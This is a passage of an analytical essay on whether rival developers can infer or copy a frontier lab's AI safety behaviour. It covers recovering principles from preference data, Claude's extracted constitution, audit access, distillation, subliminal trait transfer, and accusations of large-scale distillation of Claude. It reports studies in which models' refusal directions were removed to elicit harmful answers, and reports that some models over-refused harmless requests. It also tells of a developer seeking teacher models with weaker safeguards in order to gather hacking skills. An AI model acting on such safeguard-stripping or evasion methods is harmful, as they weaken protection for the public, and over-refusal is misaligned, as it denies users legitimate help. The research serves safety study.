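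Outsiders can see little of a developer's account monitoring through an API, because it mostly concerns other people's accounts. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 described a French advertising company that had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites. A rival could not have discovered this by sending its own requests, or worked out how Anthropic discovered it.

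Outsiders can't learn through an API about internal tests that never led to a release, though failed attempts are often worth knowing about. Anthropic, for example, wrote that its classifier prototype refused far too many legitimate requests. Without that account, another developer might spend months building the same thing and finding the same fault.

### Working back from choices to rules

Constitutional AI uses written principles to choose between answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tries to infer the principles from the choices.

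The input is a set of paired texts, each with a label recording which text somebody preferred. The output is a short list of principles in plain language. They define the best list, c, as the one that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

where p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes on the same pairs after reading the list. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match, and n is the maximum number of principles.

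To find such a list, a language model first looks at one pair at a time and proposes rules that might explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. Many of these rules are near-duplicates, so the algorithm groups similar ones and keeps one at random from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to all the pairs, voting for the first text, the second, or neither if the rule isn't relevant. The algorithm discards rules that don't help predict the choices and, by default, those that apply to fewer than 10 percent of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

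Findeis and colleagues first tested this on choices they had made up from known rules. One set of 30 pairs followed three arbitrary preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. Given the recovered principles, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 86.7 percent of these choices on average. It matched 92.2 percent when the choices followed conventional rules, such as preferring truthful answers, and 84.4 percent when the researchers reversed those rules. They scored the principles on the same 30 pairs they had used to find them, so these figures measure how well the principles describe known choices, which is easier than predicting new ones.

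A harder test used human ratings of chatbot answers but reversed every choice, so that the language model's own preferences would mislead it. Findeis and colleagues derived principles from 65 pairs of answers and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 66 percent of the new choices with the principles and 27 percent without them. With 324 pairs for deriving the principles and 324 for testing them, the figures were 61 and 34 percent. The principles clearly contained information about the choices, but in the first test GPT-4o would have scored higher, about 73 percent, by reversing its own judgement every time. That would have worked only because the researchers had reversed the data. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so using such a list also requires a capable model.

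The test most relevant to safety used ratings that Anthropic released in 2022, in which people picked the less harmful of two answers. From 100 pairs, the method produced lists of principles that helped a model agree more often with 1,000 further human choices. Every list included a principle against promoting illegal acts.

A follower could afford to try this, since Findeis and colleagues put the cost of repeating their main experiments at about $52 in API fees. But they tested the method on human and invented preferences, not on a closed model's choices. To do that, a follower would have to show the leader's model many pairs of answers and ask it to pick one from each. The answers it picks may differ from those it writes when a user asks for help.

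The method also reveals least about the rules that developers share. If the language model reading the list already rarely picks answers that help with weapons, adding a rule against them barely changes its choices, so the agreement score can't show whether the leader has such a rule. The method should work better on a leader's unusual preferences.

Even a list that fits well may not be the right one. Findeis and colleagues warn that quite different constitutions can explain the same data equally well, and that their method doesn't show what caused a choice. In three of six runs on the original human ratings, the recovered list included a preference for wordy or redundant answers. The raters probably weren't following that rule, and longer answers may just have contained more of what they wanted. A follower that trained a model on the recovered list could copy the wordiness.

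### The document inside Claude

In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, recovered a developer's actual text. He asked the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message, and the reply mentioned a section called "soul_overview". He was sceptical, because models often invent material when asked for this. By his account, quoted in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025), he regenerated the text ten times and the only difference was a missing parenthetical remark. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* adds that Reddit users obtained passages with identical wording.

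A model inventing a document of about 11,000 words would be unlikely to produce the same one ten times, so the repetition was good evidence that Claude had learned the text in training. It couldn't show whether Claude had reproduced the text accurately or what Anthropic had used it for.

Anthropic answered both questions. On 2 December 2025, Willison reported that Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company who had been working on the document, had confirmed that it was real. She said Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from example texts. She also said that the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document", and that Anthropic intended to release the full version.

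Anthropic did so seven weeks later. Its announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), is dated 22 January, but Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (2026) and Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) covered the release on 21 January.

The recovered text was about 14,000 tokens long and the published constitution was over 35,000, but Anthropic had kept working on the document, so comparing the two can't establish exactly how much of the original Weiss missed. Two Anthropic employees who shared the announcement on a forum, and who had not been heavily involved in the writing, said the constitution contained almost all of the earlier content and many additions. Anthropic removed at least one passage, which described Claude's helpfulness as critical to the revenue the company needs for its mission. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* welcomes the removal.

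A follower that read the recovered text in December would have had a good idea of the values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Since January it has been free to use the official text, because Anthropic waived its rights. It would still lack most of what turns the text into behaviour. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations in which the document might matter, answers that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible answers, but the announcement doesn't include this data. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines, for example on cybersecurity requests, which often contain detailed knowledge the model wouldn't otherwise have.

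Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. If Claude does something odd that the document doesn't cover, an outsider can't use the document to tell whether Anthropic intended it.

Claude could reproduce this text because Anthropic had trained it on the text. Models don't normally learn the settings of a separate classifier or the rules for reviewing accounts, so outsiders are unlikely to recover system-level safeguards this way.

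### One refusal, several mechanisms

Suppose a user asks two companies' chatbots how to make a nerve agent, and both reply, "I can't help with that."

Two companies' APIs can return the same five-word refusal through different safeguards. One company might train its model to refuse, so that the model writes the reply itself. Another might do no refusal training and use a separate classifier to block the request before it reaches the model, while the company's software displays a stock reply. A company could also get this result by putting an instruction in the system prompt or passing the request to a more cautious model.

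*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that people who see only a system's inputs and outputs can't tell which components it contains, so they can't study a filter separately from the model.

API responses give clues about a model's safeguards, but each clue has more than one explanation. Refusals with identical wording suggest a filter with a stock reply, though a company can also train a model to use a set phrase. Varied wording suggests that a model wrote the refusals, but it could be a second model that the filter called. An answer that breaks off halfway may mean that an output classifier stopped it or that the connection failed. Reasoning traces might settle some of these cases, but developers usually hide them. Users know that Fable 5 hands some biology questions to Opus 5 because Anthropic lets them see the switch. If the switch were hidden, they might attribute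 the weaker answers to Fable 5 itself.

Through an API, a model trained to refuse can look the same as one that relies on a separate filter. If both companies released their weights, the trained model would still refuse, at least until somebody retrained it, while the other would answer. The two can also differ under attack. In Anthropic's own tests, its first classifiers stopped most of the jailbreak attempts that the model alone did not refuse. A developer that saw Claude refusing firmly and tried to copy this with refusal training alone could match it on plain questions but do far worse against a determined attacker.

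The form of a developer's written values may also be hard to infer from its model's answers. OpenAI's Model Spec is a collection of rules, each with a stated level of authority. Anthropic's constitution has a few firm rules but relies mainly on describing a good character and explaining the reasons behind it. Yet in the essay's informal comparison, the OpenAI researcher found the two companies' models more alike than different in their answers. The researcher added that Anthropic's own auditing work had also found the models to be similar, and suggested that the contrast between the documents may lie partly in what each company chooses to publish. A follower that worked back from either model's answers might therefore arrive at much the same list of principles, without being able to tell whether the developer had trained on rules, a description of character, or both.

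### How much access auditors need

Outside auditors face many of the same obstacles, and what they can see affects whether anyone should rely on their findings. As far as the public knew in January 2024, voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had relied mainly on black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which appeared that month, argued that this was not enough. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so testers can easily miss rare failures, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase sets off. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

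With white-box access, an auditor can search for weaknesses much more efficiently and can retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability remains despite the refusals. The developer's documents on how it built the system would also help, since they could list the filters. But Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. The paper quotes this claim and calls it unsubstantiated.

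*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) made a more careful case for black-box testing that October, as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can easily repeat queries, use the same methods regardless of how the system works inside, and observe how it would behave in practice, with less of the risk that comes with deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access. Black-box testing seems well suited to checking whether a product will help with a particular dangerous request today. It is much weaker at explaining why the product refuses, or predicting whether it will still refuse after the developer changes one component.

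By 2026 the argument had largely moved on to who should get deeper access, and when. Charnock and colleagues, including Stephen Casper, who was first author on the January 2024 paper, proposed three levels. The first combines black-box access with minimal information and might be enough for a minor update. The second gives grey-box access and substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capability. The third gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as when a model's release depends on the results. They believe these levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, which doesn't define those standards in practical terms.

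They also treat time as a form of access. At the top of their scale, an evaluator has more than 20 working days, enough to design new tests and repeat the ones that went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Practice lags behind these proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access is still at the developer's discretion and often limited to a black-box API. The exceptions it names include pre-release testing by the British institute and its American counterpart, and pilot projects with METR and Apollo.

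Developers' main objection to giving outsiders deeper access is that secrets could leak. One answer is an interface that lets auditors run almost any analysis on a model without letting them copy its weights. Charnock and colleagues add confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries already use. Some of the more ambitious technical tools aren't ready for large models. For instance, secure enclaves, which protect data while a computer processes it, still require all parties to be online at once.

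These controls would also keep the leader's methods from its rivals. An auditor might learn that a company's refusals come mostly from a filter, and learn the filter's threshold and error rate, but be legally unable to tell anyone else. A follower would learn only what the published audit included. The audit could still be useful if it showed which safeguards had held up under serious testing, but the follower would have to work out how to build them.

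## What safety behaviour a student model takes from its teacher

A follower that has collected thousands of answers from a leader's model can also train a student model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models, distilling a large one into a smaller one that costs less to run. Some leading developers accuse rivals of doing it to them on a large scale and without permission. Distillation can make the student safer or less safe, depending mostly on what the developer asked the teacher and how the student behaved before training.

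### What the training rewards

In the simplest form of distillation, the developer collects prompts x and the teacher's answers y, then adjusts the student's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −E Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t of the teacher's answer, y_<t is everything before it, and p_θ is the probability the student gives that token. The sum runs over the tokens in the answer, and E averages over the collected exchanges. A token to which the student gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it gave the teacher's tokens a low probability.

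A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities can match those instead of the text. At each position it minimises

Σ_v p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_θ(v)]

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary and p_T is the teacher's probability for it. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree exactly. It gives the student more information, because a teacher that nearly chose another word reveals that too. Customers of a closed model rarely see its full probabilities, so a rival usually has to train on the text alone.

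Neither formula has a term for safety. Refusals affect training only if they appear among the teacher's answers, and the student learns the teacher's behaviour mainly on the kinds of prompts in the collection. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed this with trivia questions in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 17 percent of them correctly. Training it on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations lowered its score to 10 percent. Training it instead on about 6,000 trivia questions and answers written by ChatGPT raised its score to 22 percent, compared with ChatGPT's 31 percent.

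The same effect applies to refusals, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. A follower collects one million exchanges with a leader's chatbot, and 0.1 percent of the prompts are harmful requests. If the chatbot refuses all of them, the follower has 1,000 refusals. If a refusal takes 40 tokens and an ordinary answer takes 400, refusals make up 40,000 of about 400 million tokens, or one in ten thousand.

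Even 1,000 refusals could teach a student something, but a follower that wants a capable model has a reason to delete them. "I can't help with that" teaches the student no chemistry or programming, and some refusals reject harmless requests. A crude filter that drops every answer beginning with an apology would remove all the refusals, leaving the student to train on 999,000 examples of a model doing what the user asked.

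To copy a teacher's refusals, a developer might write 20,000 harmful requests covering weapons, fraud and self-harm, keep the teacher's refusals, and add harmless questions with similar vocabulary, as Astroware did for HaloGuard. If the teacher is a closed model, sending thousands of dangerous-looking requests might get the developer's account closed. If a separate classifier blocked the requests before they reached the teacher, the developer would collect thousands of copies of a stock reply.

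### An early test with ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues ran their experiments when many people believed cheap imitation had nearly closed the gap with ChatGPT. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of conversations users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the students' scores on factual knowledge, coding and problem solving did not improve.

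The student models learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did too in 13 percent of cases before imitation training and 81 percent afterwards. That is close to the 83 percent agreement between two of ChatGPT's own answers to the same prompt. After training, LLaMA also sounded authoritative nearly all the time, even when it was wrong.

The students did pick up safety behaviour from ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues gave them prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of prompts that tend to elicit offensive text from language models, and scored the responses with an automatic toxicity detector. The students' text became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT data, partly because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did. The researchers concluded that developers could use imitation instead of paying people to write safety examples.

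That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. Avoiding offensive language is largely a matter of style, which imitation copies well, and the test did not measure whether the students would help someone make a weapon. LLaMA had no safety training, so it had no refusals for imitation to remove. The researchers removed duplicate questions and non-English conversations from their data but do not describe filtering out refusals, so the students probably saw many.

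### Losing refusals on harmless tasks

Most followers today start from a model that someone has already trained to refuse harmful requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, September 2026) tested what happens to those refusals when the distillation data are entirely harmless. The study used three pairs of safety-trained open-weight models, each with a larger teacher and a smaller student from the same family. The students were trained on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and the loss gave equal weight to the written answers and the teacher's token probabilities.

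Each distillation was run twice, once on data with the special markers that show a chat model where the user's turn ends and its own begins, and once on plain text. In the main tests, the finished students were run with the markers, as a customer would use them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Student and test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat markers |
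|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

With chat markers, every student became less safe on both tests. The training data contained no harmful examples, so the students could not have learned this from them.

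The damage also showed up inside the models. Budathoki and colleagues defined the refusal direction as the average internal activations for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. In the Gemma student, distillation with chat markers reduced this direction's cosine similarity to the original to 0.53, where 1 would mean no change, and halved the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along it. After plain-text distillation, the similarity was 0.99. The researchers suggest that the markers are closely tied to the model's learned habit of refusing, so thousands of compliant answers that follow those markers weaken the habit. This explanation is reasonable, but the measurements don't prove it.

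A large part of the loss in safety comes from any further training on harmless tasks, so a follower could suffer it even with a perfectly safe teacher. When the researchers fine-tuned the same students on the same data without a teacher, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2 percent, slightly worse than with distillation, and Qwen's rate on HarmBench rose to 31.9 percent. Only the Llama student did much worse with a teacher on HarmBench, at 39.8 percent compared with 22.5 percent without one.

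Leaving the markers out of training is an easy precaution, but the Llama student improved less without them. Its score for following ordinary instructions rose from about 20 to 25 with plain text and to 29 with markers. A company competing on usefulness might well keep the markers.

### Distilled reasoning models

Developers often use distillation to teach a small model to reason step by step. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared three ways of producing such a model: fine-tuning on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. They paired each model with an ordinary instruction-tuned one and tested both for safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and handling of recent events.

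Distillation's worst result was on safety. On HADES, a set of adversarial prompts, the instruction-tuned models resisted 80 percent of attacks and the distilled models resisted 20 percent. On several other measures, distillation did less harm than the alternatives.

| Measure, in percent | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity with a neutral system prompt | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
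| Stereotyped answers with a neutral system prompt | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Leaks of personal details when examples encourage it | 96.5 | 88.2 | not given | 49.7 |

The distilled models complied with more attacks but refused about a third of the harmless ethics questions. An overall refusal rate would hide both errors because they partly cancel out. A developer copying the teacher could believe that its caution had carried over if they checked only whether the student still refused some requests.

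Kini and colleagues suggest that the losses come from a general drift away from the original model, which they measured with KL divergence. That fits the fine-tuned models, which drifted furthest and had some of the sharpest declines, but it fits distillation less well. On toxicity prompts, the distilled model they measured had drifted slightly further than the one trained with reinforcement learning (357 against 346), but distilled models were much less toxic on average. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of distillation, because it uses finished models from different developers, which differed in training data as well as method.

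### Transferring safety on purpose

None of these experiments was meant to pass on the teacher's refusals. Pathmanathan and Huang did try to pass on safety behaviour, in a reproduction of deliberative alignment that trained students on a teacher's reasoning about safety policies. They used seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students, so a developer can't assume that the safest teacher available is the best choice. Sharing a base model with the student didn't guarantee success either, and a further round of reinforcement learning did not close the gap between teacher and student.

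Learning from a weak teacher predictably made a student less capable. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its scores on general tests fell by 48 to 57 percent. Some small teachers made their students fairly safe, but with a loss of capability that few developers would accept.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, argue that size is the wrong thing to look at, and that trouble starts when the teacher's answers are unlike anything the student would write. They consider a common procedure in which a teacher answers both harmful and harmless prompts, a safety classifier discards the unsafe answers, and the student trains on the rest. (This filter works in the opposite direction to the one in the invented example, since it keeps refusals.) For any set of acceptable answers r, they show that

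KL(r ‖ p₀) = −log a + KL(r ‖ p₀⁺)

where p₀ is the student before training, a is the share of its own answers that pass the filter, and p₀⁺ is the distribution of those passing answers. The left side measures how far the training data would pull the student from where it started. The first term on the right is the unavoidable price of satisfying the filter. The second is extra, and disappears only if the data look exactly like the student's own acceptable answers.

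ThinkSafe therefore uses no outside teacher. The developer adds an instruction to each harmful prompt, saying that the request is harmful and the student should refuse. The student writes its reasoning and a refusal, and Llama Guard filters out any unsafe results. The developer then trains the student on the remaining refusals and on the student's own answers to harmless prompts. This method relies on the student being able to recognise harm when it is pointed out, even if the student would normally comply.

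Lee and colleagues compared this method with others on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. SafeChain and STAR-1 use larger teachers, and STAR-1 keeps only the 1,000 best examples. DirectRefusal trains the model to refuse without reasoning first. These are the results for the student with 1.7 billion parameters. The first column is the average rate of harmful answers across three tests, and the second shows refusals of XSTest questions, which sound dangerous but are harmless.

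| Method | Harmful answers, % | Harmless requests refused, % | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training added | 46.6 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| DirectRefusal | 26.7 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| SafeChain | 49.6 | 1.6 | 60.9 |
| STAR-1 | 30.6 | 10.8 | 65.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 22.5 | 2.0 | 64.4 |

DirectRefusal made the model safer mostly by having it refuse everything that looked suspicious. SafeChain barely affected how the student handled harmless requests, but it reduced its reasoning ability somewhat and made it slightly less safe overall, because harmful answers on one of the three tests rose from 36 to 58 percent. On the same test, the 4-billion-parameter student's harmful answers rose from 8 to 41 percent. A developer could download a safety dataset, train on it in good faith and release a more dangerous model.

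The evidence that outside teachers damage reasoning is weaker than the theory might suggest. The smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, saw its reasoning score fall from 45.0 to 39.9 with SafeChain and 41.7 with STAR-1, but only to 44.0 with ThinkSafe. But at 4 billion parameters, STAR-1 didn't lower the score, and SafeChain lowered it by only about half a point. Lee and colleagues themselves say that the divergence alone doesn't determine performance.

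*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) also makes the teacher from a copy of the student. It computes a refusal direction much as Budathoki and colleagues did, then adds it to the copy's activations. The altered copy refuses everything, including harmless requests, so it is useless as a product but is a consistent source of refusals.

Copying this teacher wholesale would ruin the student, so the method copies very little of it. The developer first has the altered model respond to harmless prompts and picks out the 50 tokens whose probabilities rise most consistently compared with the original. The student then writes its own answers to 100 harmful prompts, and at each position the loss is

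Σ_{v ∈ S} p_s(v) log [p_s(v) / p_t(v)]

where S is the set of 50 tokens, p_s is the student's probability and p_t the altered model's. This is KL divergence with the roles of the two models reversed, and it leaves the other tokens out of the loss.

On seven safety tests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 4.6 to 1.5 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2.9 to 0.9 percent for Qwen3 4B. The rate fell less for Llama 3.2 3B (from 5.3 to 4.1 percent) and barely changed for Llama 3 8B (from 3.8 to 3.5 percent), where a rival method did better. Average scores on general ability changed by less than one point for all four models.

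These models already refused nearly everything on the tests, so there was little room to improve. A teacher like this could make a student refuse too much, but the main results include no set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. They do include AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, on which the Qwen2.5 student's win rate fell from 96 to 94 percent. Li and colleagues can therefore show that the student hasn't started refusing everything, but it might still be more likely to refuse a nurse's question about lethal doses.

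A follower can copy ThinkSafe and SafeSteer without any answers from the leader's model. It needs its own model's weights, some harmful prompts and the paper describing the method. If the follower's model has already had some safety training, copying the published method may work better than copying a safer model's refusals.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire a trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a student on the remaining numbers, and the student acquired the same preference.

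The theoretical explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights are θ₀ + δ, where θ₀ is the shared starting point and δ is the small change that gave the teacher its preference. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly Jδ, where J is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The dot product of that movement and δ is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the input was about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer applies.

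A willingness to help with crimes might pass from teacher to student the same way a preference for owls does. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of this willingness transfers. They weakened the refusals of two teacher models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, by subtracting the refusal direction from each model's activations at five strengths. They then trained fresh copies of the original models on the weakened teachers' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a control student on answers from the unaltered teacher. Finally, they gave all of the models 100 harmful requests from a public test.

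The transfer ratio τ is the rise in the student's rate of harmful answers over the control student's, divided by the rise in the teacher's over its unaltered self. A value of 0 means that nothing passed on, and 1 means that everything did. For the most heavily altered Qwen teacher, this was

τ = (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) ≈ 0.61

In Qwen, transfer grew steadily as the teacher gave more harmful answers. In Llama 2, it stayed low at first and then jumped. When the Llama 2 teacher gave harmful answers to 45 percent of requests, the student did so for only 5 percent. When the teacher reached 94 percent, the student reached 25 percent, a ratio of 0.25. The ratio was 0.32 for the most heavily altered Llama teacher, but that figure is less reliable because 19 percent of that teacher's outputs on the test were garbled.

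These ratios are rough because they come from 100 test prompts and one automated judge. The channel may also not have been entirely hidden, since the students trained on full written answers, and a model with weakened refusals might write about ordinary subjects in a visibly less cautious way, with fewer warnings. König and colleagues also say that a test with random steering directions is still needed to check whether any disturbance of the teacher would have a similar effect.

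The control students trained on harmless data, like the students of Budathoki and colleagues, but their rates of harmful answers rose by only one or two percentage points. Their data came from an identical copy of themselves, so the small rise fits the argument in *THINKSAFE* that a student's own answers change it least, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

### Whether the two models must share a base

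Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights, and for a while shared starting weights seemed necessary. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) supported this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen and OLMo, an open model family, in both directions. None of the six students showed a clear increase, and several mentioned the animal less than before. With the OLMo teacher that preferred tigers, for example, the rate at which Qwen named tigers fell from 8.4 percent to 2.6 percent.

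Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning does not strictly require a shared base. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small models whose developers released versions with different starting weights and different orders of training data. They trained thousands of students on number sequences under many settings, and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

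| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control, % | Median rise among those, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

In the fourth row, 5,010 students scored above every control, when chance would rarely have produced more than 586. So the effect is real, but usually tiny without a shared base model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the student's general command of language got worse, which a company would try to avoid.

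Matching probabilities worked much better across models. The student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In the main comparison, students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. The preference transferred partly because the teacher gave words for bears a higher probability even where no bear appeared in the text, and the student could learn directly from those probabilities. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply, and transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished.

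Results also vary by trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which analysed 30 traits, describes the effect as apparently brittle but found that related traits tend to transfer in clusters.

These results suggest that hidden transfer accounts for little of the copying between companies. A follower that collects text from Claude or ChatGPT normally trains a model with different starting weights, and it can't see the teacher's full probabilities. Its model therefore probably won't pick up the teacher's caution from answers about algebra. If the follower wants its model to refuse requests, it has to collect examples of refusals or train that behaviour some other way. The same differences give some protection against a teacher's hidden faults, but only when the data is as bare as number sequences. Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers in which preferences passed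 between model families through filtered ordinary prose, which can carry far more meaning than numbers.

The risk is greater when both companies build on the same open-weight model. Suppose one company removes the refusals from a Qwen model and publishes a large set of its coding answers. A second company checks that none of the answers is harmful, then trains its own copy of the original Qwen model on them. This is close to the experiment in which the student's loss of safety was up to 61 percent of the teacher's. Inspecting the data wouldn't reveal the problem, so the second company would have to test the trained student with harmful requests.

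## How safe models accused of copying turned out to be

Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale without permission, and warns that the resulting models lack Claude's protections. American and British government testers have examined models from three of these developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), and Zhipu (which makes the GLM models and operates abroad as Z.ai). Some refusals held up well and others were missing altogether, but the testers couldn't see how the models were trained.

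### What Anthropic says its rivals collected

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used proxy services that resell access. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic holds the logs.

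According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic made another accusation in June, saying that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July alone and added Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the list of accused developers. The table combines the February and September figures.

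| Company | Period | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before the February disclosure | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive material |
| Moonshot | Before the February disclosure | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Before the February disclosure | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
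| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Improving and grading records of its own users' sessions |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, cleaning and grading data, hacking skills |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |

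The totals cover such different periods that they can't be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, more than three times Moonshot's daily average. Anthropic gives no count for SenseTime, which it says bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

Many of these exchanges would not have given a student model examples to copy. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its three million exchanges, over ten days in June, to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric, using it as a reward model. Training on those scores would teach a student model which answers Claude scores highly, without showing it how Claude writes.

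Anthropic's lists of targets don't include Claude's refusals. The closest item is DeepSeek's request for "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. Such training teaches a model what not to discuss, but it shields the government from criticism and doesn't protect anyone from weapons. The rubrics might have included safety, but Anthropic doesn't describe their contents.

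Refusals could still have got into the data by accident, most likely through Moonshot's customers. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, presented the replies as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. If a few customers asked for help with crimes, the saved data would include Claude's refusals unless Moonshot removed them. DeepSeek also forwarded requests, but it selected people using coding tools, who probably rarely asked about subjects such as nerve agents.

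Zhipu, by contrast, seems to have looked for a teacher model that refused less. Before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, it tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. If Anthropic's account is right, the strongest safeguards kept Fable's hacking skills out of the student model's training data, and the student learned from models that refused less often.

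Anthropic repeated the accusation about GLM-5.3 in October. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic mainly described its countermeasures in its post, but also said that distilled models often circulate without proportionate guardrails.

### What Beijing and the companies have replied

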